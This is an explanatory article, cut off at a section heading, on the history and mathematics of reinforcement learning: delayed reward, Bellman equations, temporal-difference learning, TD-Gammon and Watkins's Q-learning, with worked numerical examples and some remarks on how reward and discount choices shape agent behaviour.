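# Learning from delayed rewards: temporal-difference learning, Q-learning and the safety of reward-driven agents

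## Delayed reward and the decision process, 1950s to 1983

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards, which are numbers that score how things are going. Nobody shows it the right action. Much of the difficulty comes from delay. If a checkers player moves a man off the back row on the sixth move, the damage may not appear until the fortieth, when an enemy piece slips through the gap and becomes a king. The player then loses, and that loss is the only feedback, even though most of the forty moves were good. To learn from it, the player has to trace the loss back to the sixth move. Two methods from the end of the 1980s, temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, gave computers a well-understood way of doing this, and related methods are now used to train language models.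 The ideas behind them are older and come partly from game-playing programs and partly from the mathematics of planning.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program for the IBM 704 computer that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre, sixteen at a time from a list of 38, and the program learned by changing the weights. To choose a move, it worked backwards from the scores to the present position, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine.

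Samuel's games ran to about 34 moves a side, and the final result would have given the program only one piece of information about all those decisions. He therefore had it make a correction after every move. The program compared the saved score of its previous position with the backed-up score of the current one, which came later in the game and from a deeper search. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta meant that the earlier score had been too low, so the features that had raised it should get more weight; a negative delta meant the reverse. He wrote that the aim was to make the present score "look like that calculated for the terminal board position" of the likeliest line of play. Richard Sutton, who developed the general theory in 1988, identified this as the earliest use of a temporal-difference method.

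After eight or ten hours of play, Samuel's program could beat him, but after 28 practice games one version still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. The program also credited the wrong moves. Samuel had made it ignore small deltas to keep the weights steady. Quiet positions produce small deltas, so credit went to the positions that allowed spectacular captures instead of the earlier ones that had set them up. To correct this, he let the comparison reach back over more moves until delta was large enough to count. He conceded that this could push credit too far back and that nobody had a precise way to place it.

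In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave this difficulty the name it still has, the credit-assignment problem. A single win or loss is the only basis for judging a vast number of internal decisions. Dividing the credit or blame equally among them works only if the decisions hardly depend on one another, which is not the case in an interesting game.

Samuel kept one feature of the scoring fixed, the difference in the number of pieces. A program that only adjusts earlier scores to match later ones can match them perfectly by scoring something that never changes, and Samuel gave the number of squares on the board as an example. The fixed feature tied the scores to winning. He also noted that if this feature's sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away.

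### States, actions, rewards and values

Richard Bellman and others developed the mathematics of delayed consequences separately, in their work in the 1950s on decisions made in stages. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, and a small example can introduce the parts.

A fisher lands a catch at a harbour, where a dealer will pay 1 for it immediately. The market in town, one step away, pays 2, but on one day in five no buyer turns up and the fisher has to carry the catch back to the harbour and choose again. The *states* are the harbour and the market, with a final state once the fish are gone. The fisher has two *actions* at the harbour, sell and carry, and only one at the market, offer the fish. The *reward* is the money received on each step, often 0. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and not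 on how the fisher got there. If fish rotted on the road, the state would have to include the age of the catch as well as its location.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, for instance "always carry". The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Delaying a reward of 1 by ten steps reduces its value to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, when γ = 0.9, and to about 0.90 when γ = 0.99. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough horizon of ten steps when γ = 0.9 and a hundred when γ = 0.99. The weights fall gradually, so a reward at the horizon still counts for more than a third of its full value.

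Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and Andrew Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, gives mathematical simplicity as its main advantage. It also affects behaviour. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and an agent that pursues it can lose access to larger rewards later. Samuel had already used a similar method to make his program progress toward a win. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win within reach, so the program had no reason to prefer the moves that made progress. He reduced each score slightly for every step it was passed back from a future position, which made the program pursue a win sooner when ahead and delay a loss when behind.

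The *value function* of a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return when starting in state s and following π. The *action value*, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Because a value predicts all the reward that follows, a state can have a high value even when reaching it brings no immediate reward. For example, the fisher gets no reward for arriving at the market, but the market is the state with the highest value.

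### Bellman's equations and value iteration

Adding up every possible future would be hopeless in any large problem. Bellman's way round it was to notice that the return splits into the next reward and the discounted return from the next state. For a fixed policy this gives one equation per state:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

R is the average reward for the policy's action, P(s′ | …) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. For the policy "always carry" at γ = 0.9, the average reward at the market is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the fisher returns to the harbour with probability 0.2. So V(market) = 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V(harbour), and V(harbour) = 0.9 × V(market). Solving these two equations gives 1.91 for the market and 1.72 for the harbour. Selling on the quay has an action value of 1, so carrying is better.

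That answer depends on γ. If γ is 0.5 and the fish, prices and odds stay the same, the value of "always carry" from the harbour falls to 0.84, and the fisher should take the dealer's money.

Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989), stress two properties of this equation. First, the value function is the only function that satisfies it in every state. Second, it lets an agent with correct values judge a decision by looking one step ahead, even when the decision's effects extend far into the future.

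For the best possible policy, the equation takes the best action in each state in place of the policy's choice:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

The same condition for action values is

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)

Anyone who has the table of Q\* can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest entry in the current state's row, and no longer needs the probabilities. Watkins's Q-learning (1989) takes its name from Q\*.

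The maximum rules out solving the equations by ordinary linear algebra. *Value iteration* solves them by repetition: start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side for every state, take the result as the new guess, and go round again. From a guess of zero everywhere, at γ = 0.9, the fisher's values develop like this:

| Sweep | V(harbour) | V(market) | Better action at the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
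| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | sell |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.78 | carry |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.86 | carry |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.89 | carry |
| limit | 1.72 | 1.91 | carry |

On the first sweep, the harbour's update still uses a value of zero for the market, so the dealer looks best. On the second, the update includes the market's price, and the market becomes the better choice. If the only reward were forty steps away, the starting state's value would take forty sweeps to change. The procedure reaches the right answer from any starting guess because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

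Value iteration assigns credit properly, but it is not yet learning, because it needs P and R before it begins. Somebody has to tell the fisher, for example, that buyers stay away one day in five. Barto, Sutton and Watkins exclude dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, from the learning methods for this reason. The size of the table of values is another obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. A real fisher doesn't have the probabilities or the table and can only remember particular days at the market.

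### The pole-balancer of 1983

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) presented a convincing way to learn from delayed reward without a model in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their task was a simulated cart on a short track with a pole hinged to its top. At each instant the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Its only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls too far or the cart hits the end of the track. In a later version of the task, the controller makes fifty decisions a second, so a failure may follow hundreds of pushes, and the last few were probably not the mistake.

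The system had two parts. The *actor* held one adjustable weight for each of 162 regions, formed by dividing the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed into coarse ranges. It added random noise to the current region's weight, then pushed the cart right if the total was positive and left if it was negative. Each region also had a fading trace of how recently the cart had been there and which way the actor had pushed. When a good or bad signal arrived, each weight changed in proportion to its trace.

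With failure as the only signal, this scheme punished whatever happened shortly before the pole fell. The *critic* improved the signal by learning to predict, for each region, how much failure lay ahead. The change in that prediction from one step to the next, together with any actual failure, became the actor's reward for the step. A push that took the cart from a safe region to a dangerous one now drew a penalty immediately, long before the pole fell. Barto later explained that an actor seeking only this immediate reward is in effect seeking long-term reward, because the critic's predictions already take the future into account.

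*Learning by State Recurrence Detection* (1987), by Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, reports the most useful test of whether the critic helped. They ran the actor with and without its critic, ten times each for 100 trials. By the end, the actor alone averaged 1,578 time steps before failure, and the actor with its critic averaged 131,297. Ten runs without tuning are thin evidence for the exact ratio, but the gap is more than eightyfold, and Rosen and colleagues had no reason to favor the critic because they were promoting a rival method. BOXES, an earlier program by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers, had balanced a pole for 72,000 steps without a critic, but only after 600 trials.

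In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) ran the controller on physical equipment and called the balancing a by-product of avoiding a cost. The reward itself did not describe balancing. The approach is attractive, and matters for safety, because the designer supplies only the reward and the learner works out everything else from the reward as written.

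In a small 1985 experiment reported in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto gave a pole-balancing learner an extra penalty, a tenth of the penalty for failure, whenever the pole stood within one degree of vertical. They wanted it to balance the pole while avoiding that zone, and the share of time spent there fell from 22% to 8%. When they raised the penalty, the share fell further, but the learner also began to fail more often, because hitting the end of the track had become relatively attractive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 on every step forever adds up to 1, the same as the penalty for failure. If the extra penalty is any larger, the learner can maximize its reward by crashing.

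No theory explained why the 1983 system worked. The actor's policy changed while the critic was still learning to predict that policy's results, and nobody could say what policy the pair would settle on or whether it would be the best available. In the memoir *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Christopher Watkins recalls reading the paper over and over on a flight home from California in 1987, after Sutton had handed him a copy at a workshop. The algorithm seemed to him unconnected to any other theory, "a new small island that had risen by itself out of the ocean". He searched his employer's library for the missing framework and found it in a 25-year-old textbook, Bellman and Dreyfus's *Applied Dynamic Programming*. But the textbook's methods required complete knowledge of the decision process, which the pole-balancer did not have when it started.

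## Temporal-difference prediction, from 1988

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) studied the critic from systems like the pole-balancer on its own. Without an actor, the policy stays fixed, and the critic only has to predict the eventual outcome from the present state.

Sutton's opening example is a forecaster who gives, every day, the chance of rain on the coming Saturday. The conventional way to improve is to wait for Saturday and compare all the week's forecasts with the actual weather. Sutton instead compares each forecast with the next day's forecast. If the forecaster gave 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, after seeing another day's weather, Monday's figure was probably too low. The forecaster can raise the figure for days like Monday at once, though Saturday may still turn out dry. Much of the theory of temporal-difference (TD) learning concerns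 when it is a good idea to learn from a later forecast before the outcome is known.

### The update

The simplest version, TD(0), makes one correction after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received in the transition, and s′ is the state it has reached. The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, r + γV(s′). The target combines the reward just received with an existing estimate of later rewards. The full expression in brackets is the *TD error*, usually written δ, which is positive when a step went better than predicted. Moving one estimate towards another in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

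Suppose the fisher from the earlier example always carries the catch to market, and currently values the harbour at 1.00 and the market at 1.60, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Walking to the market earns nothing, but the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 1.60 − 1.00 = 0.44, so the harbour's value rises to 1.044. No buyer turns up and the fisher walks back. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 1.044 − 1.60, about −0.66, so the market's value drops to 1.534. The update doesn't use the one-in-five probability of finding no buyer, so days without a buyer affect the values only when they happen.

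A final state has a value of zero by definition, so the last update of an episode (one complete run of the task) uses only real reward. Sutton pointed out that Samuel's checkers program lacked this link to real outcomes, because it never adjusted the score of a game's last position to match the result. Samuel's fixed term for the number of pieces only partly made up for this, since the adjustable terms could come to cancel it, and Samuel saw his program get worse during long runs of self-play.

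*Monte Carlo* methods wait for the outcome. They use the same update with the actual return G as the target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ G − V(s) ]

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, compares the two methods on a drive home from work. The rewards are minutes elapsed and there is no discounting, so a state's value is the time remaining. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, finds rain, makes good time on the highway, gets stuck behind a truck and arrives after 43 minutes. The last two columns give the full error at each point, before it is multiplied by the step size.

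| Point on the drive | Minutes elapsed | Predicted total | Monte Carlo error | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, raining | 5 | 40 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 35 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 30 | 40 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The TD errors add up to 13, which is the Monte Carlo error for the first prediction. This holds in general, with discounting included, so long as the estimates stay still during the episode:

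G − V(s₀) = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

A Monte Carlo update corrects every earlier prediction for everything that happened afterwards, whereas TD(0) corrects each prediction only for the surprise on the next step. At the car, the two corrections have opposite signs. The clear highway suggested that 40 minutes was too high, so TD(0) lowers the prediction. The truck then made 40 minutes look too low, so Monte Carlo raises it. If the truck was just bad luck, it shouldn't change the prediction made at the car by much.

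TD learning can also update its predictions before the final outcome is known. A driver stuck in a jam can apply the TD correction immediately, while a driver using Monte Carlo learning has to get home first. Plain Monte Carlo learning doesn't work on tasks that never end, because they have no complete return to learn from.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembles the TD error. This is still the leading account of those signals, although some neuroscientists now dispute how much of them it explains.

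### When a guess is better than the outcome

Sutton uses a board game to argue for learning from guesses. A player knows from long experience that a certain position is bad and leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns from outcomes pairs the new position with a win and rates it highly. TD(0) pairs it with the bad position and rates it poorly. The lower rating is sounder because the win came from luck later in the game.

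An example in Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with eight episodes of an unknown process, without discounting. One episode starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The task is to estimate the values of A and B from these episodes.

For B, both methods give 3/4, since six of the eight visits gave a reward of 1. For A, Monte Carlo gives 0, because the process visited A once and the return was 0. TD replays the eight episodes repeatedly with a small step size until the estimates settle. A's only transition gave a reward of 0 and led to B, so its TD error is V(B) − V(A). This error is zero only when V(A) equals V(B), so TD gives 3/4 for A as well.

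Monte Carlo's estimate fits A's single observed return exactly, while TD's estimate of 3/4 is off by 3/4. But TD's estimate is correct for the process most likely to have produced the data, in which A always leads to B and B gives a reward of 1 three times in four. If the process is Markov, what happens after B doesn't depend on how B was reached, so all eight visits to B are evidence about A, and 3/4 is the better forecast for the next episode that starts in A.

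TD's estimate is correct only if that condition holds. If B is in fact worthless whenever the process arrives from A, then 0 is the correct estimate, and TD will stay wrong as long as the description of B leaves out where the process came from. Sutton himself gave such a case, in which the bad position always leads to a win if the player reached it from the new one. He thought these cases would be rarer than those where TD helps, which seems plausible for board games but depends in general on how well the designer has chosen the states.

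Sutton proved that the eight-episode result generalizes to any finite set of episodes. When TD(0) replays the episodes with a small enough step size, it converges to the values that would be exactly correct if the most likely Markov model of the data were true. Computing those values directly for n states requires storing about n² transition frequencies and doing up to about n³ operations each time new data arrive, while TD(0) stores only n numbers.

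### From one step to the whole return

Between one step and the whole episode there are many possible targets. The *n-step return* uses n real rewards and then an estimate:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 1 this is the TD(0) target, and once n reaches the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo return. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, describe the choice of n as a trade-off between bias and variance. *Bias* is the average error caused by a wrong estimate V, and a larger n reduces it because V is weighted by γⁿ in the target. *Variance* is the scatter caused by chance, and it usually grows with n because the target sums more random rewards.

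Long delays make both problems worse. If every reward has independent noise with the same standard deviation and there is no discounting, the noise in a hundred-step return has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward. TD(0) avoids most of that noise but learns slowly, because on a fixed path each episode moves information about a final reward back by only one state, as each sweep of value iteration does.

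Sutton's TD(λ) avoids committing to a single n by averaging all the n-step returns, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time:

G^λ = (1 − λ) [ G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + … ]

At λ = 0.5, the one-step return gets half the weight, the two-step return a quarter, and so on. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), setting λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo, and values in between give methods that fall between the two.

Taken literally, the formula needs rewards that have not arrived yet. *Eligibility traces* get round this by working backwards. Each state keeps a number e(s) that records how recently the agent was there. On every step all the traces shrink by a factor γλ, the current state's trace goes up by 1, and every state's value then moves in proportion to its trace:

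V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

When γ = 1, a state that the agent visited once, ten steps ago, receives about 35% of the current correction at λ = 0.9 and about 0.1% at λ = 0.5. Over an episode, a state's total correction is α times δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, a sum that developers later used in training language models. Sutton proved that at λ = 1, the learner's changes exactly match those of the conventional method if it applies them only at the end of the episode. The learner can add up these changes as it goes, without storing the whole sequence.

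### The random walk

Sutton tested the effect of λ on about the simplest process that has states and a delayed outcome. Seven states, A to G, are arranged in a row. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The outcome is 1 at G and 0 at A, so the correct value of a state is the probability of reaching G from that state: 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 for B to F. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and gave the same sets to TD(λ) at seven settings of λ. He measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the learned and correct values, averaged over the training sets.

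In one experiment each learner replayed its ten walks until the values settled. The average errors plotted in Sutton (1988) lie between about 0.19 and 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. This surprised people who knew that the λ = 1 method gives the smallest possible error on the training walks. But ten walks are a small and lopsided sample, so fitting their outcomes as closely as possible also means fitting the chance variation in them.

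In the other experiment, the learners saw each walk only once, starting from a value of 0.5 everywhere. With the best step size for each λ, the errors were between about 0.10 and 0.20. The worst setting was again λ = 1, but the best was now near 0.3. TD(0) did less well here because a single pass gives it little chance to carry information back to earlier states. If the values of D, E and F are all 0.5 and a walk runs straight through them to a win, TD(0) changes only F. The errors were lower than in the replay experiment, probably because 0.5 is a sensible starting guess here and one pass doesn't move the values far from it.

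The test favored TD in one respect, because a random walk is Markov by construction. Sutton also chose the best step sizes by comparing the results with the correct values, which a real learner doesn't have. But he did this for every λ, and the λ = 1 method also did worse across a wide range of step sizes.

Researchers have taken much longer to settle whether TD's advantage holds in general. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, start from a bound that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2000. Under this bound, the largest error after a round of k-step updates is, roughly, at most the sampling noise in k rewards plus γᵏ times the previous largest error. Pan and Schölkopf object that this leaves out the randomness in which state comes next and in the estimate stored there. A learner that began with perfect values would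 only make them noisier by bootstrapping, so the explanation that bootstrapping trades variance for bias can't be complete.

They prove that, for a table of values and a fixed policy, the long-run variance of TD is never higher than that of Monte Carlo, whatever the number of steps. This is partly because TD pools data. An estimate that uses several different next states also draws on all the earlier experience gathered from those states. In their setting every state gets the same number of samples, so if all sampled paths lead to the same next state, pooling gains nothing and TD can be as noisy as Monte Carlo.

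*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still calls the effect of bootstrapping hard to analyse in theory, despite strong evidence that it helps. Some recent evidence comes from *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which trained a model to estimate, partway through a robot's task, the chance that the robot would succeed. The model's estimates tracked the robot's progress substantially better when it was trained on TD targets than when it was trained on final outcomes.

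### What the early proofs established

Before 1988 nobody had proved that any TD method converges to correct predictions. Sutton proved it for TD(0) on processes that always end eventually. In the case of a table, where each state has its own entry, the argument is short. Let x be the list of average errors, one for each state. After each sequence, it changes as follows:

x ← (I − αD(I − Q)) x

Q holds the probabilities of moving between non-final states, I is the identity matrix, and D holds the average number of visits to each state in a sequence. Sutton showed that when α is small enough, repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks any starting error to zero. The proof relies on the learner updating each state as often as the process visits it. This becomes important when states share parameters, because values can then diverge under a different pattern of updates.

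Sutton proved only that the estimates converge on average. With a constant step size, they keep fluctuating around the correct values with each new outcome. He also conjectured, but did not prove, that the result holds for λ between 0 and 1. Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the average predictions converge for general λ, and that the predictions of TD(0) converge with probability one if the step sizes shrink suitably. In 1993 Jaakkola and colleagues proved convergence with probability one for TD(λ), on a finite process that always ends and whose rewards have finite variance.

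These theorems guarantee accurate prediction of whatever reward the learner receives under a fixed policy. They don't guarantee that the policy is good or that the reward measures what its designer cared about.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program went well beyond those conditions. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Backgammon has over 10²⁰ possible states, far too many for a table, and the dice create several hundred possible continuations per turn, which makes deep search impractical. The network took in a board position and estimated the chances of four outcomes, an ordinary or a double-value win for either side. It played both sides, each time choosing the move that led to the position it rated best for the side moving. TD(λ) adjusted the network's weights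 after every move, and the game's actual result served as the final target.

The network began with random weights, so it played its first games at random, and they could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. One version had 40 hidden units (the network's internal nodes) and no expert knowledge in its inputs, which gave only the number of pieces on each point. After 200,000 games it reached a strong intermediate level, about as good as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from records of expert games, used hand-designed features and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

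Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network, and the combined program outperformed every earlier one. Its results against leading human players, including former world champions, are below. The 1998 result, against the reigning world champion, comes from the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*.

| Version or year | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
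| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 1998 series | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

Later versions also searched a few moves ahead, so learning does not account for all of the improvement. The samples are also small. Every game is worth at least a point, so between equal players the luck of the dice alone leaves an uncertainty of at least 0.16 points per game over 40 games. Experts' response to the program's judgments is better evidence. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", a risky advance of a single piece. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost pieces higher, and analysis that played out the positions thousands of times supported this choice. Within a few years, slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. Kit Woolsey, then among the world's top-ranked players, called the program's positional judgment "far better than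 mine".

No theorem predicted TD-Gammon's success, because the network shared its weights across all positions and its policy changed with every update. Its estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which is too coarse for master play. It still chose moves well because similar positions had similar errors, which largely cancelled when it compared them. Tesauro also thought backgammon was unusually suitable. The dice force a self-taught player into varied positions and help to bring even random games to an end, and small changes to a position usually change its value only slightly. His comparison with Neurogammon doesn't isolate the contribution of TD learning, because TD-Gammon had both a different learning rule and an unlimited supply of games.

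TD-Gammon also had the rules of the game, so it could list every legal move, evaluate the board each one would produce, and choose the move that led to the highest value. An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead can't use state values to choose actions this way, however accurate the values are.

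## Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989

Watkins found a way for an agent to learn which actions are best without knowing where they lead, and he came to it by thinking about animals.

As a graduate student at Cambridge from 1982 to 1985, Watkins tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He made no progress and took a job at Philips. In his memoir, *Reinforcement Learning*, he recalls interrupting a dull talk at the 1987 workshop to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied, "Oh that's all been done", but Watkins didn't think it had. Sutton liked the question, so he gave Watkins the pole-balancing paper.

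Bellman and Dreyfus's textbook assumed a fully known decision process. Watkins instead imagined a small animal living inside an unknown one and experiencing it one state at a time. He asked whether the animal could learn the best policy and how much it would need to remember. He realised that it could carry out Bellman's calculation in small pieces, using each experience to correct a stored value. He called this incremental dynamic programming, and from the family of algorithms it led to, he chose the simplest, one-step Q-learning. In the spring of 1989 Barto was on sabbatical at Watkins's old college, where he commented on a draft of the thesis and became one of its examiners. Barto was soon going back to the United States, which gave Watkins a deadline, and he submitted the thesis in May.

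The thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), starts from behavioural ecology, where researchers used dynamic programming to calculate the best behaviour for an animal. Watkins thought it implausible that animals do such calculations themselves, so he looked for ways to reorganise the work so that an animal could manage it. He also distinguished learning the best policy from following it, since an animal might learn it but not always follow it. The abstract describes Q-learning as an incremental Monte Carlo method, meaning that it learns from samples without waiting for the final outcome. The thesis also extends this kind of learning to hierarchical policies, reviews earlier methods, offers some simpler ones without proof and describes demonstration programs.

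### The algorithm

The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. In the form that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave it, the procedure is short enough to list in full:

1. Fill the table with any starting values, using zero for final states.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Choose an action a and perform it.
4. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
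5. Change the entry for s and a, and no other:

   Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

6. Take s′ as the current state and go back to step 2, or start a new episode if s′ is final.

The expression in brackets is a TD error that uses the largest entry in the next state's row as that state's value. The agent needs to remember only the state it just left and the action it took there.

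A fisher with a finished table decides at the harbour by comparing the entries for selling and carrying. Those entries already reflect what the dealer pays and where carrying leads, so the fisher needs no model of the world. The table is larger than a table of state values, though, because it has an entry for every action in each state instead of one entry per state.

Action values also make Bellman's equation easier to estimate from single experiences. The equation for V\* takes the maximum of several averages, one for each action, and a single experience is a sample from only one of them. In the equation for Q\*, the maximum is inside the average, so each time the agent takes action a in state s, it gets one unbiased sample of the right-hand side, calculated with the current table. The agent averages these samples by making many small corrections to the table.

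Step 3 lets the agent choose its action in any way. The update changes the entry for the action the agent took, so its reason for taking that action makes no difference. The target uses the table's highest value for the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. Learning the value of one policy from experience generated by another is called *off-policy* learning. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that even an agent acting at random will learn the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink suitably. They also pointed out that the experiences needn't be consecutive, so the agent could use old records in any order.

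The thesis also gives a more general version that learns from the rewards of several steps at once. This version is harder to combine with exploration, because the return includes the results of any random actions taken along the way. The one-step rule avoids this problem because it uses only one real action, the one whose value it is updating.

A table of action values doesn't record why an action is good. Watkins, in *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, later gave the example of leaving a lecture theatre with two doors. The value of each position reflects only the better door from there, and the plan for leaving by the other door is lost. If someone locks the better door, a Q-learning agent has to relearn the values step by step, while an agent with a map could work out the new route at once.

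He also called the return "an artificial construct". Suppose ten paths lead into a state and ten lead out of it, making a hundred complete paths. A designer might want to rank these in any order, but the return of a path is the sum of its parts, so the designer can set only twenty numbers, one for each half-path. If the worth of the second half depends on the first, the state has to include what happened earlier. Watkins's example is collecting a list of items in a supermarket. A list of twenty items allows about a million combinations of things already in the basket, and the table needs a separate set of entries for each. Royal Holloway, Watkins's university, says the idea of an agent living in a Markov decision process has dominated the field since his thesis, and suggests that researchers may not have examined it enough.

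### A reward on the third step

In lecture slides titled *Reinforcement Learning*, Watkins describes a rat on its way to a cup of food. The rat has received nothing by the halfway point, and Watkins asks why it doesn't learn that going halfway is pointless and stop setting out.

A task with three states shows how Q-learning deals with this. In state 1, the agent can stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, or walk on to state 2. From there it can only walk on to state 3 and then to the end, with a reward of 1 for the third step. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.5 and all values start at 0. The table shows the estimated value of walking on from each state after each complete walk.

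| Walk | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the first walk, only the last step produces a TD error, so only state 3's entry changes. On the second walk, the step from state 2 leads to state 3, which now has a value of 0.50, so state 2's entry rises by half of 0.9 × 0.50. State 1's entry first changes on the third walk. The rat does learn halfway along, because the place it reaches has acquired a value.

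Walking on from state 1 is worth 0.81, compared with 0.5 for stopping, but its entry doesn't pass 0.5 until the sixth walk. An agent that always takes the action with the largest entry may never walk that many times. If it happens to try stopping first, that entry rises to 0.25 while the entry for walking is still 0, so it stops every time after that. The entry for stopping approaches 0.5, which is correct, and nothing the agent experiences will ever contradict its table. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it avoids this only by choosing to walk three times in a row at the start, which has a one-in-eight chance.

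The usual remedy is to act at random occasionally. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, with probability ε the agent picks at random from all available actions, and otherwise it takes the one with the largest entry. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent that has settled on stopping will still walk on in one episode out of twenty, so its six walks will take about 120 episodes. The episodes in which it stops don't affect the entry for walking. An agent that learned only the value of state 1 under this mostly-stopping policy would arrive at about 0.52, a blend of the two actions' values that doesn't show which action is better.

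High starting values can also help. If every entry starts at 1, even a purely greedy agent tries both actions before settling on walking. In a large world, though, it would spend far too long trying everything. Watkins has called the control of exploration the other half of the algorithm.

As with the fisher, the right answer depends on the discount factor. Walking delays a reward of 1 by two steps, so it is worth γ², which is less than the 0.5 from stopping when γ is below about 0.71. At γ = 0.7, walking is worth 0.49, so the optimal agent stops, even though walking would bring twice the reward. More experience won't change this, because stopping is the optimal behavior under the specification. The discount factor is as much a part of that specification as the rewards are, though people often treat it as a technical setting.

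The "puddle world" in Watkins's slides shows how easily this can go unnoticed. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 1, with a penalty of 0.001 for each dry step and 0.02 for a step in a puddle, and γ = 0.99. From a position of value V, an extra step on dry ground lowers the return by 0.001 + 0.01V. Near the goal, where V is almost 1, this is about 0.011, nearly all of it from discounting. The penalty for a puddle step is 0.019 more than for a dry one, so the optimal agent won't take even two extra steps to avoid it. Where V is 0.3, an extra step lowers the return by only 0.004, and the agent will take four extra steps to avoid the same puddle step. The list of rewards doesn't show that the length of detour the agent will accept depends on V.

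### Sarsa and the cliff

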